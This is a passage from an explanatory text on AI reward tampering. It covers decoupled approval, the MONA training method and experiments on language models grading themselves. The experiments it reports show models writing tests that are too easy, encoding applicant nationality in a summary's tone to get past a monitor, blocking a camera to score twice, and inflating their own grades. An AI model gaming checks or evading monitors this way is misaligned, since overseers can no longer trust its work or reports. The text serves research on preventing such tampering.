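- An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that received advice on the long-run value of each action, and maximized that advice one step at a time, mostly collected apples. When it happened to be next to a block, it picked the block up.

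The third agent had a reason to grab a block within reach but none to walk towards a distant one, because the gain from walking would have come at a later step. An incentive analysis of its objective predicts both.

Decoupled approval, the method from Uesato and colleagues, aims to remove the immediate gain as well. The agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, independently chosen action. Suppose the correct approval is 1 for "work" and 0 for "push", but pushing a block adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, "push" scores 10 and "work" scores 1. If it pushes half the time and asks about an independently chosen action, the average feedback is 1 + 5 = 6 for "work" and 0 + 5 = 5 for "push". Pushing raises both scores equally, so "work" still scores 1 higher. This would fail if the corruption depended on which action the agent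 asked about, for example if the block added 10 only to feedback about "push".

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), on language models. During training, each action is scored only by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an agent with this objective has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, although it may have one on its current reward and on the overseer's approval.

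In the three-action game, both "wait" and "flip" earn an immediate reward of 1 after "diamond". A standard agent prefers "flip" because it leads to more reward at the third step. A MONA agent doesn't count that later reward, so it waits if the overseer approves of "wait" even slightly more than "flip". But the "fake" action from the earlier game raises the reward immediately, from 1 to 2. To deter it, the overseer's approval of "wait" would have to exceed its approval of "fake" by at least 1. MONA is therefore a remedy for tampering that takes several steps, but not for tampering that raises the reward immediately.

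The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

| Setting | Way to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests that are too easy, then code that passes them | High observed reward, poor code | Lower observed reward, better code |
| Loan decisions | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary | Scored above the honest limit | Scored at about the honest limit |
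| Camera game | Block a camera with one box, then score with two | Blocked the camera | Did not block the camera |

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the programming task, the model wrote tests and then code, and separate high-quality tests measured the code's actual quality. In ten training runs with each method, multi-step cheating appeared under both, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected training in subtle ways.

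In the loan task, the model summarized an application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent learned to avoid nearly all penalties. But the ordinary agent encoded nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. Because they changed nationality directly, this is strong evidence that the ordinary agent was using it.

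The camera game, a small gridworld, is the closest to input tampering. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the run ends when a camera sees this happen, so the agent can score twice if it blocks the camera. A MONA agent, which looks one step ahead, did not learn to block the camera, but agents that looked far enough ahead did. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without cheating.

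The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems sensible without seeing its results. As a result, a MONA agent will also not learn excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems.

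MONA needs control over training and a suitable overseer, but not access to a planner or to readable beliefs. The paper acknowledges that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model that has picked up another goal elsewhere might still cheat over several steps.

### Letting a model grade itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to removing a single arrow from a causal influence diagram. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per run to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.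 A third condition had no self-grading.

Their theoretical argument is that if an agent can always give itself the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, then giving itself the maximum earns at least 1 − r more. For summaries, where honest training reached a score of about 0.2, the advantage is about 0.8.

When its own grades were the reward, Llama soon gave its summaries about 0.95, while their measured quality was about 0.05. Across the summarization tests, grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 when they didn't determine the reward and by about 0.92 when they did, so the models were already overconfident and the incentive made the gap much larger. Part of that increase may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. On sentiment, where correct answers are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 with the incentive and close to zero or negative without it.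 A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got 75% of the answers right.

These results support the causal approach, since cutting the connection from grade to reward removed much of the inflation. However, the models were small and could tamper simply by writing a high number. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because people may use the grades to decide whether to deploy it. In a causal influence diagram, that would be another path from the grade to something the model values. To draw that path, the designers would have to know that the model valued deployment.
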